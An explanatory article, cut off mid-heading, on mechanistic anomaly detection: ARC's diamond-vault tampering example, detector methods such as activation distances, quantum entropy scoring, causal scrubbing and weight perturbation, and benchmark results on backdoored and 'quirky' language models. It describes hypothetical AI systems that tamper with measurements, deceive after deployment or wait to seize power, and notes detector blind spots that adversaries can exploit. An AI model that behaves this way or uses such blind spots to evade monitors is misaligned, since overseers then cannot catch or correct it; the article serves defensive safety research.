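# Erik Jenner's sequence on empirical mechanistic anomaly detection

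## The detection problem and where it came from

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed AI safety technique that aims to flag an output when the network produced it for reasons unlike those behind its outputs on a set of trusted inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works mostly on the theory of AI alignment, introduced the idea in 2022 and has tried to formalize it mathematically. In *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection*, a sequence of Alignment Forum posts from April 2024, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels argued for building test problems and practical detectors alongside that theory.

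The sequence has two posts. The first, *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), is by Erik Jenner alone. It is dated 4 April and explains the idea for readers who come from interpretability research. Jenner credits ARC with many of its ideas, but says that he is not affiliated with ARC and that the post gives his own perspective. The second, *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), is by Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels, though Jenner wrote most of it. It lists twelve research directions. Neither post reports an experiment. Jenner planned further posts on counterarguments and subtleties, but in June 2026 the sequence's page still listed only these two.

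### The diamond and the camera

MAD grew out of an older problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first technical report, introduced an imaginary security system named SmartVault, which Jenner borrows. An AI operates a vault's machinery to protect the diamond inside from robbers, and a camera points at the diamond. For simplicity, Jenner supposes that the AI is a predictor, which takes a sequence of actions and outputs the camera images that would follow. The owners can run many candidate sequences through it and carry out one for which the predicted images still show the diamond.

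The owners care about the diamond, but they choose action sequences by the camera picture. A robber could put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond safely in place. An action sequence that lets this happen scores as well as one that keeps the robber out, so the selection procedure does not steer away from it. This is measurement tampering, in which the sensors show a good outcome that has not happened.

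Jenner is hopeful because a good predictor probably carries information about the tampering. Suppose the robber sets up the screen badly, so that some of the real background shows, and the predictor still gets the image right. It is hard to see how it could do that without representing the screen somewhere in its internal computation. This argument is plausible but may not hold for a given network. If it does, the predictor already contains the information the owners want.

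The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed using that information without asking the model to report anything. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. In those cases, the normal reason for the picture is that the diamond stayed put. For each new prediction that the diamond will appear, ARC then asks whether it will appear for that reason or another. In one of its examples, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but the reason changes from the camera catching light from a stable arrangement of atoms to somebody having engineered an object to reflect the same light.

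ARC uses "reason" to mean an explanation of why these particular weights, run on these inputs, yield this pattern of predictions. This excludes explanations based on training, such as that the model predicts a steady diamond because training pushed its predictions towards reality, and diamonds are in fact steady.

To make that exact, ARC hopes to use heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that, unlike proofs, can be revised in light of further considerations. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on to √120. With no further information, the sensible guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the guess to 90.5. A heuristic argument about a network's weights would serve as the explanation of the network's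 behaviour on trusted inputs, and a detector would test whether the same argument still accounts for its behaviour on a new input.

### An explanation without labels

Jenner reaches the same question from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. He supposes that the SmartVault predictor has a very simple structure: it first computes its best guess about the vault's state (diamond safe, diamond gone with a screen up, or diamond gone with no screen), then turns that state into a picture. "Diamond safe" and "diamond gone with a screen up" produce the same picture.

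Researchers who study this network's internals know none of that in advance. Understanding everything it does could be very hard, especially if they don't know how someone might tamper with the camera. So they study it only on inputs that they are sure involve no tampering, such as action sequences that they wrote themselves and whose effects they understand. On those inputs, they trace how the parts connect and what each one stands for. They still don't understand other parts of the network, but those parts never seem to matter on these inputs.

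On the trusted inputs, the researchers could explain the value of every part they had studied from the values of the parts feeding into it, all the way to the picture. When an input with tampering arrives, some part takes a value that its known inputs do not explain, because the blurred region has influenced it. The researchers still don't know what the blurred region computes, but they can tell that it had an important effect on this input and none on the inputs they studied, which is enough to raise an alarm.

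Jenner's key observation is that this check never used the labels. It tests only whether the known parts account for a given part's value, and that part could stand for "diamond safe" or for something nobody could name. A detector therefore needs a subgraph, meaning a selection of the network's parts and the connections between them, that suffices to explain the behaviour on trusted inputs. Software could search for such subgraphs without making them intelligible, and because no human has to understand the result, other kinds of "explanation" become candidates too.

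The argument works for the network Jenner drew because tampering uses a part of the computation that nothing else uses. Real networks may not be separated this neatly. ARC discusses a model that answers honestly in training and deceptively once deployed, and expects both kinds of answer to involve the same parts of the model. ARC hopes that the honest answers would still vary with the model's beliefs, and the deceptive ones with its strategy. A list of active parts would miss that difference. How useful a subgraph is therefore depends on how closely it describes what each part normally does, which Jenner's toy example leaves open.

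### The task

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels define a MAD task by three components:

- a function *f*, in practice usually a neural network;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the behaviour of *f* is normal by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, each of them normal or anomalous depending on how *f* handles it.

Whoever trains the detector has *f* and a sample of trusted inputs. They may also have untrusted inputs, but no labels marking which are anomalous. With labels, the task would be ordinary supervised classification. The lack of labels also fits the motivating cases, since owners who could reliably label tampering would have much less need for a detector.

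In ARC's earlier version of the question, *f* runs the model and returns a single number for some property of its output, such as whether the diamond will appear safe. Over a training set *D*, this number varies around its mean, E[*f*]. Given a new input *x*\*, ARC asks how much of the deviation *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the normal reasons for variation on *D*, and how much from new ones.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs. Outputs don't help in the vault, because the robber's screen exists to produce the usual picture. Inputs are also unreliable, since ARC points out that a model might behave anomalously on an innocuous input or normally on an outlier. Mark Xu of ARC said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that a system outside its training conditions may start doing things that are bad in ways nobody can measure. A detector that relies on the available measurements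 can't catch these, so ARC looks at the system's reasoning instead. Jenner therefore reads the name as "[mechanistic anomaly] detection", the detection of anomalies in the mechanism by whatever means.

Jenner presents mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as a relaxation of a larger goal, building an AI system that never does anything too bad. MAD flags outputs as they are produced instead of preventing every bad one from the start, and it flags outputs produced for unusual reasons instead of bad outputs. Jenner accepts that many flagged outputs will be harmless, but he hopes that, under the right notion of "unusual reasons", every bad output will be flagged. People could then discard the flagged outputs or use the detector as a training signal.

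One of ARC's examples shows the drawback of the second relaxation. Suppose the trusted data contains no attempted robberies, and the AI later stops a robber by a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason absent from the trusted data, so the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag a screen in front of the camera.

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels write that "unusual reasons", or anomalous mechanisms, have no generally accepted formal definition, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. For now they rely on intuitive judgement and hope that a standard set of example problems can stand in for a definition. A definition would have to specify how finely to divide a network's workings. Tampering is normal if "predict the picture from the state of the vault" counts as one mechanism, but treating every small variation as a separate mechanism makes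 almost everything anomalous. ARC illustrates the second problem with a model that has a billion equally important ways of predicting that objects stay put. An input that relies on just one of them could look as exceptional as tampering.

Later work has not filled this gap. Christiano and colleagues examined several formal properties that a good heuristic estimator might satisfy but found none satisfactory. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the lack of good methods for dividing a network into mechanisms, since current tools can show which learned features are active on an input but not which mechanisms are. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) write in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that there is no principled way to determine whether an output came from normal or anomalous internal mechanisms. Their formal setup still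 uses the trusted set to define "normal".

### Online, offline, and how to keep score

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, distinguish two settings by the data a detector can use. In the online setting, the detector trains only on trusted data and scores each new input on that basis. In the offline setting, it can also use the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before scoring them.

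They compare the offline setting to a situation where some failures are tolerable, so people can collect examples of bad behaviour as it occurs and use them to make it rarer. The online setting stands for high-stakes problems, where the detector has to catch the behaviour the first time it arises. An example would be an AI that behaves well until it can seize power and then turns on its operators.

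EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier report from Johnston and Belrose's research group, explains why offline detection is often easier. If a system has only a few anomalous ways of operating, a large batch will contain many examples of each, and they may stand out as a cluster. This advantage could disappear if every anomaly is of a new type.

The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous input a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose two anomalous inputs get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal inputs get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first anomalous input scores higher than all three normal ones and the second scores higher than two, so the detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives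 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector with an AUROC near 1 can still raise too many false alarms to be practical, because AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are. A detector that catches every anomaly and flags 1 per cent of normal inputs has an AUROC of at least 0.99. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, then among a million inputs it will correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each false alarm.

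### The case for experiments

Although there is no agreed definition, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels think experiments can proceed alongside the theory, mainly because good tests are easy to create. Judging whether an interpretability method has explained a network involves some notion of human understanding, which is hard to measure. A MAD benchmark, by contrast, needs only a network with two known ways of producing its outputs and a record of which one it used on each input. Researchers can make such networks, for example by training in a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Interpretability researchers could use the same benchmarks to test whether their tools improve detection, and the experiments would provide a baseline for any practical algorithm that comes out of ARC's theory.

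ARC had called for experiments in a 2022 post, suggesting backdoors among other test problems. It argued for starting with anomaly detection instead of working on ELK directly, on the grounds that existing models already pose hard anomaly detection problems but not hard instances of ELK.

A benchmark with known answers may be a poor proxy for the cases that matter, where nobody knows the answers. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels call this a serious concern. They propose building many benchmarks that each isolate one expected difficulty, looking for methods that do well on all of them, and attacking the detectors to make the tests harder. This is a sensible response to difficulties people have anticipated, but it offers less protection against others. They also acknowledge that real applications may supply extra information, such as failed attempts at tampering or a handful of known anomalies.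 Specialised methods could then do better than generic ones, though the generic methods would still provide a baseline.

They also argue that work on backdoors, adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and out-of-distribution detection already offers methods, datasets and people with the right skills, although much of it addresses different threats. They add that in 2024 very few people were doing empirical work on MAD aimed at catastrophic risks. Besides their own work, which was often part-time, they list a benchmark on measurement tampering from the AI safety group Redwood Research, which had no concrete plans to follow it up, and single experiments in two papers on other subjects. Two years later, Keenan and colleagues still described approaches aimed specifically at MAD as rare and the literature on backdoors as much larger.

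## How detectors decide that a computation is unusual

There is no agreed definition of an anomalous mechanism, so a detector has to measure something else in its place. Each method below measures the network on trusted inputs, compares those measurements with the ones from a new input, and returns a score. Someone still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Keenan and colleagues suggest, for instance, a threshold that flags 5 per cent of the trusted inputs. The methods differ greatly in what they measure and in which anomalies they are likely to miss.

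### Distances between activations

The simplest approach Jenner describes is ordinary outlier detection, applied to the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Researchers run the network on the trusted inputs and record the activations at some layer, which gives one long vector *h* per input. From these they compute a mean *μ* and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the vectors spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new vector from the trusted mean is

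*D*(*h*) = √[(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)].

If the entries of the activation vector vary independently, the Mahalanobis distance is found by dividing each entry's deviation from its trusted mean by its standard deviation and then taking the ordinary distance. Suppose there are two entries, with trusted mean (0, 0) and standard deviations 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) scores 3/2 = 1.5. The point (0, 1.5) is half as far from the mean but scores 1.5/0.5 = 3, because the second entry rarely varies that much on trusted inputs. Fitting a Gaussian to the trusted activations and flagging activations that have low probability density under it gives the same ranking, because the density falls as this distance grows.

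When a layer has thousands of entries and the trusted set has only a few hundred inputs, the trusted activations have no variance in some directions, so Σ has no inverse. Johnston and colleagues also tried measuring distance only along the top principal components, the directions in which trusted activations vary most. This avoids the problem but can discard the directions in which an input is unusual. In the example above, keeping only the first direction would give the point (0, 1.5) a score of zero.

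A single Gaussian describes the trusted data badly if they form several clusters. The local outlier factor instead compares the density of trusted vectors around the new vector with the density around its nearest neighbours, so it can flag a point in the gap between two clusters. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress vectors and rebuild them. Researchers can train one on trusted activations, then flag any input whose activations it rebuilds poorly.

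Jenner calls such methods arguably unprincipled when they treat activations as meaningless vectors, though he expects them to be strong baselines. They measure whether the network's internal state is unusual, not whether the unusual part affected the output. A normal input can therefore score highly just because it is harder than the trusted ones. EleutherAI plotted the activations of a model answering questions about city populations and found that one direction separated normal from anomalous inputs, while another separated the easy trusted questions from the harder test questions. The Mahalanobis distance counts deviations along both directions. It can also miss an anomaly whose activations stay within the usual range, and Keenan and colleagues note that an adversary can cause this deliberately.

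### Excess variance in a batch

In the offline setting, a detector can look for patterns across the whole test batch. EleutherAI credits Jenner with one such method, the "quantum entropy" score, which adapts a backdoor defence called SPECTRE. It starts by rescaling the test activations with the trusted mean and covariance:

*h̃* = Σ^(−1/2) (*h* − *μ*).

In these units, the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction. Normal test data should have a variance close to 1 too if they come from the same distribution. If the test batch has a variance well above 1 in some direction, a group of anomalous inputs may be the cause.

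This can work even when no single anomaly stands out. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, note that a typical outlier may look much like a typical normal point, while many outliers with the same slight bias can still shift the statistics of the whole dataset. Their score adds up a point's squared deviations in all directions, giving more weight to directions with more variance. Applied to the rescaled test data, whose covariance matrix is Σ̃, the score is

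*τ* = *h̃*ᵀ *U* *h̃*, where *U* = exp(*α*Σ̃) / tr exp(*α*Σ̃).

The trace in the denominator makes the weights add to 1. The number *α* sets how much extra weight the score gives to high-variance directions. At *α* = 0 all directions count equally, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. As *α* grows without limit, only the direction of greatest variance counts. Dong and colleagues found that intermediate values work better than either extreme, since the Mahalanobis distance can miss a shared bias and the top direction alone misses outliers that lie in other directions. The version in *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) also divides the exponent by the largest excess variance, which keeps the effect of *α* comparable between batches.

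In a two-dimensional example, half the test batch is anomalous and shifted by 2 in the second direction. After rescaling, the batch has variance 1 in the first direction and 2 in the second. With *α* = 2, the weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. A point at (2, 0) scores 0.48 and a point at (0, 2) scores 3.5, although both have a Mahalanobis distance of 2.

SPECTRE has no trusted data, so it has to estimate what clean data look like from a contaminated set in which anomalies are rare. In MAD, the trusted set supplies that estimate directly. The score still doesn't identify the cause of the excess variance, which harder or more varied test inputs can also produce. If every anomaly is of a different kind, the anomalies may not share a direction.

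### Explanations that fail on new inputs

Activation distances don't measure how the network's parts affect one another. A detector based on Jenner's partial-explanation argument could use this structure by searching for a subgraph, or circuit, that accounts for the network's behaviour on trusted inputs.

Jenner proposes testing a candidate circuit with causal scrubbing, a technique from interpretability research. The simplest version runs the network on a trusted input but replaces the values outside the circuit with those from other trusted inputs. If the circuit accounts for the behaviour, the network's loss, which measures its prediction error, should stay low. The detector then repeats this process with each new input and flags those on which the loss is much higher than on the trusted data.

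In the vault example, scrubbing would overwrite the part that represents the robber's screen with a value from an input without a screen. The network would no longer have the information it needed to predict the picture, so its loss would rise.

Finding the circuit is hard, partly because there are so many candidates. A network with only 100 connections has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible subsets, and testing each one means running the network on many inputs. A practical search has to restrict the candidates and find good ones without trying them all, and Jenner names both as open challenges. The search also needs to favour small circuits. The complete network explains all of its own behaviour, including anomalies, so a detector based on it would never flag anything. But a circuit that is too small will fail on normal inputs that need a rarely used part of the network.

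Even a good search may find the wrong explanation, because many explanations can fit the trusted data and some of them may also fit the anomalies. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* therefore proposes a variant that runs a separate search for each untrusted input. The search looks for an explanation that works on the trusted data but fails on that input, and the detector flags the input if there is a match. It therefore flags an anomaly such as tampering even when a broad explanation covers it, as long as the search can find a narrower one that doesn't.

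This approach requires a new search for every input and raises the risk of false alarms. If any explanation were allowed, the search could always return "the network works as usual except on this exact input", which would fit the trusted data perfectly and fail on the input being tested, so every input would look anomalous. The limits on the search space therefore largely take the place of a definition of "mechanism".

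Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels also suggest using causal abstractions. A causal abstraction is a simpler model whose variables correspond to parts of the network, so that changing a variable in the simpler model has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. A detector could fit a causal abstraction on trusted inputs and flag inputs on which it does not match the network. They think causal abstractions are less general than the heuristic arguments ARC is pursuing, but that researchers can already use them at scale.

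### Attribution patching and sparse features

Some detectors apply the simple outlier scores to something more informative than raw activations, such as how much each component contributed to the answer. The direct way to measure this is to replace a component's activation, rerun the rest of the network and see how the output changes, but this takes a separate run for every component.

Attribution patching approximates all of these effects at once. If a component's activation is *o*, the replacement is *o*′ and *S* is some number computed from the output, then

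Δ*S* ≈ (*o*′ − *o*)ᵀ ∂*S*/∂*o*.

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every component. For an activation of 2 with an average of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4, replacing the activation with its average should change *S* by about (0.5 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.6.

Johnston and colleagues used this on "quirky" language models, which they had trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one kind of name and by a faulty rule when it contained another. They defined *S* as the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". They estimated the effect of replacing each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, and then applied the Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor to these effects. An input could stand out because a head had an unusual influence on the answer, even if the activations looked ordinary.

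The approximation assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, which may be wrong for large replacements. The choice of components also matters. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI swapped activations between pairs of prompts that were identical except for the kind of name. On several datasets, much of the switch between correct and faulty answers ran through a connection between two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that alternate with attention in these models. Patching only attention heads could not have revealed this connection. This swapping can't serve as a detector because it requires known examples of the anomalous behaviour.

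Detectors can also use features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a recognisable concept. Johnston and colleagues computed a Mahalanobis distance on these features, treating them as independent. They also tried a simpler score, which counts the features active on a test input that were never active on the trusted data.

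Counting new features makes sense if anomalous behaviour involves concepts that normal behaviour does not. But a small trusted set will also lack many harmless concepts, and each of those adds to the count. EleutherAI raised another problem, which is that a quirky model might work out both the correct and the faulty answer on every prompt and choose between them only at the end. The same features could then be active whichever answer it chose, and only their effects on the output might differ.

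### Fine-tuning on trusted data

A much older idea from backdoor defence is to train the network further on trusted data, in the hope of removing its response to the trigger. A detector could then run an input through both the original and the retrained network and flag it if the output changes a lot. Jenner notes that the extra training does not always remove the response. Trusted data contain no triggers, so the training does not directly penalise responding to one.

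The method can't work for some problems, even in principle. If a model behaves well only until it can seize power, the trusted data are just its ordinary training data, on which it already does well. Fine-tuning would repeat the training that produced the problem, with few errors left to correct and no pressure to remove the hidden plan. In most backdoor experiments, by contrast, researchers taught the model its bad behaviour with explicit examples, so further training without those examples differs substantially from the original training.

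### Perturbing the weights

Keenan and colleagues use losses rather than activations to detect anomalies. They make many small changes to the network's weights and record the loss on each input after every change. They assume that if two inputs rely on the same mechanism, slightly damaging it should raise the loss on both. An input is therefore suspicious if its losses don't rise and fall with those of the trusted inputs.

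They first divide the trusted data into two parts. One part guides the nudges: each step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss on this part, pulls them back towards their original values and adds random noise. The other part serves as the reference for comparison. Since new inputs have no labels, the method measures loss against the answer the original network gave, whether or not it was correct. The score for an input *x* is

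Det(*x*) = Agg over trusted *z* of Cov[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)],

where ℓ is the loss, *w* the nudged weights, *ŷ* the network's original answer and Agg a way of combining the results, by default their average. A low score indicates an anomaly.

Keenan and colleagues usually replace the covariance with a correlation, because the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more and this can dominate a covariance. Suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 over four nudges. A test input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6 correlates perfectly with it. Another test input, with losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, has the same average and spread as the first but a correlation of zero with the trusted input. For image classifiers, it often works better to average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, since a normal picture of an aeroplane only needs to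 resemble other pictures of aeroplanes.

The theoretical argument concerns which weights matter to which inputs. In some directions, a small change to the weights sharply increases the loss on trusted data. In others, which Keenan and colleagues call flat, the weights can move with little effect. A hidden mechanism that depended on the sharp directions would tend to disturb normal behaviour, and somebody would probably notice. They conclude that a stealthy mechanism has to sit mostly in the flat directions. To a first approximation, the covariance between two inputs' losses is

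Σᵢ *g*ᵢ*g*′ᵢ / (*βλ*ᵢ + *γ*),

where *g*ᵢ and *g*′ᵢ are the sensitivities of the two losses to direction *i*, *λ*ᵢ is the sharpness of that direction, and *β* and *γ* are settings of the nudging procedure. If one input is sensitive only to sharp directions and the other only to flat ones, every term is zero.

Real networks do not divide this cleanly, so Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. On clean images, the 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90 per cent of the loss's squared sensitivity. On images with the backdoor trigger, reaching the same share took 1,605 directions. They also derived a condition for detection when the two kinds of input overlap, which requires a certain quantity to exceed 1. The quantity was 1.15 in this network, so the condition was narrowly met. The derivation relies on an approximation that is not strictly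 valid for neural networks, and they present it as geometric intuition. They leave open whether the pattern holds in larger models.

If the argument is right, it may also explain why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor intact, since training on trusted data would hardly move the weights in flat directions. The argument is less reassuring for a model that uses the same mechanisms to deceive and to answer honestly, because a small change to the weights could then affect the losses on both kinds of answer similarly.

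The method takes a lot of computation because the network has to process every trusted and test input again after each nudge. On Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, 1,000 nudges took about 12 seconds per input on one H100 processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods based on activations. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, they took 26 seconds. In a test on an image classifier, about 250 nudges worked nearly as well, which would reduce the computation considerably. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor to pick out suspicious inputs and this method to check them. That saves computation, but the method would never run on an anomaly that the activation monitor missed.

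Detectors also need trusted inputs on which the network's mechanisms are normal, and correct outputs alone do not guarantee that. A backdoored network may give the right answer on an image that contains the trigger because the right answer happens to be the attacker's target. If such images get into the trusted set, the backdoor becomes part of what the detector treats as normal. When Keenan and colleagues contaminated up to 5 per cent of the trusted set with the trigger they were trying to detect, performance declined gradually. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

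## The test problems and what detectors achieved on them

To score a detector, researchers need to know which test inputs are anomalous, even though the detector doesn't. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* names several kinds of test problem that supply this knowledge:

- **Backdoored models.** The researchers choose the trigger, so they know which inputs contain it.
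- **Quirky language models.** The researchers choose the name in each prompt, so they know which rule the model should follow.
- **Measurement tampering.** The researchers know the true outcome as well as the measurements, and look for cases where every measurement is good and the outcome is bad.
- **Adversarial images.** The researchers alter the pictures themselves, so they know which ones are anomalous.
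- **Natural mechanism distinction.** This resembles backdoor detection, except that the model picked up the "anomalous" behaviour in ordinary pretraining and nobody had to insert it.

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels think natural mechanism distinction might be a better proxy for realistic problems than backdoors. But the correct answers are harder to establish, because researchers who did not install a mechanism need another way to find out when the model uses it. The experiments below all use the other four kinds of problem.

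Jenner's Python library *cupbearer* is meant to make such experiments comparable. It defines a common interface for tasks and detectors, so researchers can run any detector on any task. It also includes training and evaluation scripts and a few baselines. Most published results come from separate experiments with different models, data and measures, so they don't form a single ranking.

### Tampering with measurements

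Redwood Research's *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the story of the vault into a benchmark of four text datasets. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. On the trusted examples, the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted examples include "fake positives", where every measurement indicates success but the outcome is bad. A technique's score is its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones.

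In the diamond task, each input is a short Python program. The program represents a vault as a list that starts with a diamond object in it, and a protector and a robber each run code that may change the list. Three measurements check the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. If the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, the hardness check still passes. In a fake positive, all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone.

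The other three tasks are less literal versions of the same problem:

- In *generated stories*, GPT-4 writes about an AI that has to reach a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find in three checks, and the true outcome is whether, according to GPT-4, the money is really in the account.
- In *text properties*, the question is whether a passage meets a certain condition, and the measurements look for signs that other conditions can also produce.
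- In *function correctness*, the question is whether a program works, and the measurements are its test cases. A function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first one will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

For each task, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of using it to build a classifier for the true outcome. They compared these classifiers with simple baselines and with a model trained on the true labels, which served as a ceiling.

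On the diamond task, four techniques beat the baselines, but the paper's text and its summary table disagree about how close they came to the ceiling. On the stories and the text properties, the best technique was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations. Roger and colleagues trained it to recognise examples whose measurements contradict one another. Such contradictions suggest that somebody tried to tamper with all the measurements but changed only some. The probe beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling. Training it also requires examples of failed tampering, which the basic MAD task does not provide.

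No technique made much progress on function correctness, where the simple baselines did better than the more elaborate methods. The model predicted individual test results poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements. Jenner's reason for hope was that a predictor good enough to get tampered measurements right probably represents the tampering. This model often got the measurements wrong, so it is hardly a test of that argument. In 2024, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels still considered most methods tried on the benchmark simple and thought better ones were likely. They also wanted more tasks as hard as function correctness, but with strong reasons to think them solvable.

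### Alice and Bob

Quirky models offer a cleaner anomaly, because the same model answers the same questions in two ways. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 quirky models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a consistent mistake when it contains Bob. On addition problems, the mistake is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so the model's answer to 12 + 14 is 36. On geography questions, it is to place a city in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero.

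The datasets also rank questions by difficulty. The trusted data are Alice's answers to the easiest quarter, and the detector has to tell Bob from Alice on the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation where people can check only the easy cases.

To detect anomalies, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to predict Alice's answers, then measured the Mahalanobis distance of the probes' combined outputs from their average on trusted data. With the best types of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95 over eleven datasets. This average excludes Population, where all the easy questions have the same answer. Detection was nearly perfect on most of the datasets where the model had clearly learned to treat the two names differently. With one of the best probes, the AUROC fell to 0.88 on capital cities, 0.83 on the science questions in SciQ and 0.79 on questions about authors.

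Mallen and colleagues also found that probes trained on the true labels recovered the correct answer from the final layer almost as well in Bob's prompts (AUROC of about 0.862) as in Alice's (about 0.867). This fits EleutherAI's suspicion that a quirky model may compute the correct answer in both cases, and it is a reason not to expect the model's computation to differ much between them.

Mallen and colleagues' detector may have been responding only to the absence of the name Alice. Every normal prompt contained that name and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could get a perfect score this way. Theirs had no direct access to the text, but the name affects the activations.

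### More names, lower scores

To remove this shortcut, EleutherAI replaced Alice and Bob with sixteen "Alice-like" and sixteen "Bob-like" names. The trusted data use four of the Alice-like names, and the test data use the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. An unfamiliar name no longer identifies an anomaly, because the normal test prompts also have unfamiliar names. The shift from easy to hard questions remained.

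Detection became harder on most datasets, and much harder on several. On Mistral 7B, the best online detector, the Mahalanobis distance on activations, had an average AUROC of 0.87. The best offline detector, the quantum entropy score, had an average of 0.94. These averages exclude the datasets on authors and capitals, where the model began to overfit before it learned to treat the names differently.

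Few datasets had results near the average. On seven of the ten, quantum entropy scored close to 1 and the Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988. Every method did poorly on SciQ and on Sentiment, which involves judging whether a review is positive. Methods based on activations also did poorly on natural language inference (NLI), which involves judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, but attribution patching did notably better there.

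Johnston and colleagues later ran a similar set of experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The best offline score was again quantum entropy on activations, with an average of 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama. The best online averages were 0.852 and 0.762. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, they give 0.816, lower than the 0.871 in EleutherAI's update. The breakdown by dataset for their online detectors shows where the difference between the models lies:

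| Dataset | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
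| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

The best detectors were perfect or nearly so on arithmetic for both models. The average detector for Llama performed close to chance or worse on everything else.

Some of the low scores on Llama are weak evidence about how well the detectors work. On the test questions in NLI, SciQ and Hemisphere, Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, so there was hardly any anomalous behaviour to detect. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases from their results, but the breakdown still includes them, which makes Llama's overall averages hard to interpret.

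Two datasets also had a flaw in their labels. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99 per cent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 per cent of the hard ones. In Population, it was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones, because Mallen and colleagues' dataset asks whether a city has more than 30,000 people and counts small cities as hard. Normal test inputs therefore have answers that never or almost never occurred in the easy questions used to train the detector, so they may all look unusual. Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets to see how well detectors would handle the shift, but acknowledged that it was extreme and unintended. It does not always prevent detection, since Mistral's detectors averaged 0.909 on Population.

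Detectors failed most clearly on Sentiment. Llama did learn the quirky behaviour there, and the labels are much less unbalanced, but the average detector still performed close to chance on both models.

### Detecting the name or the reasoning

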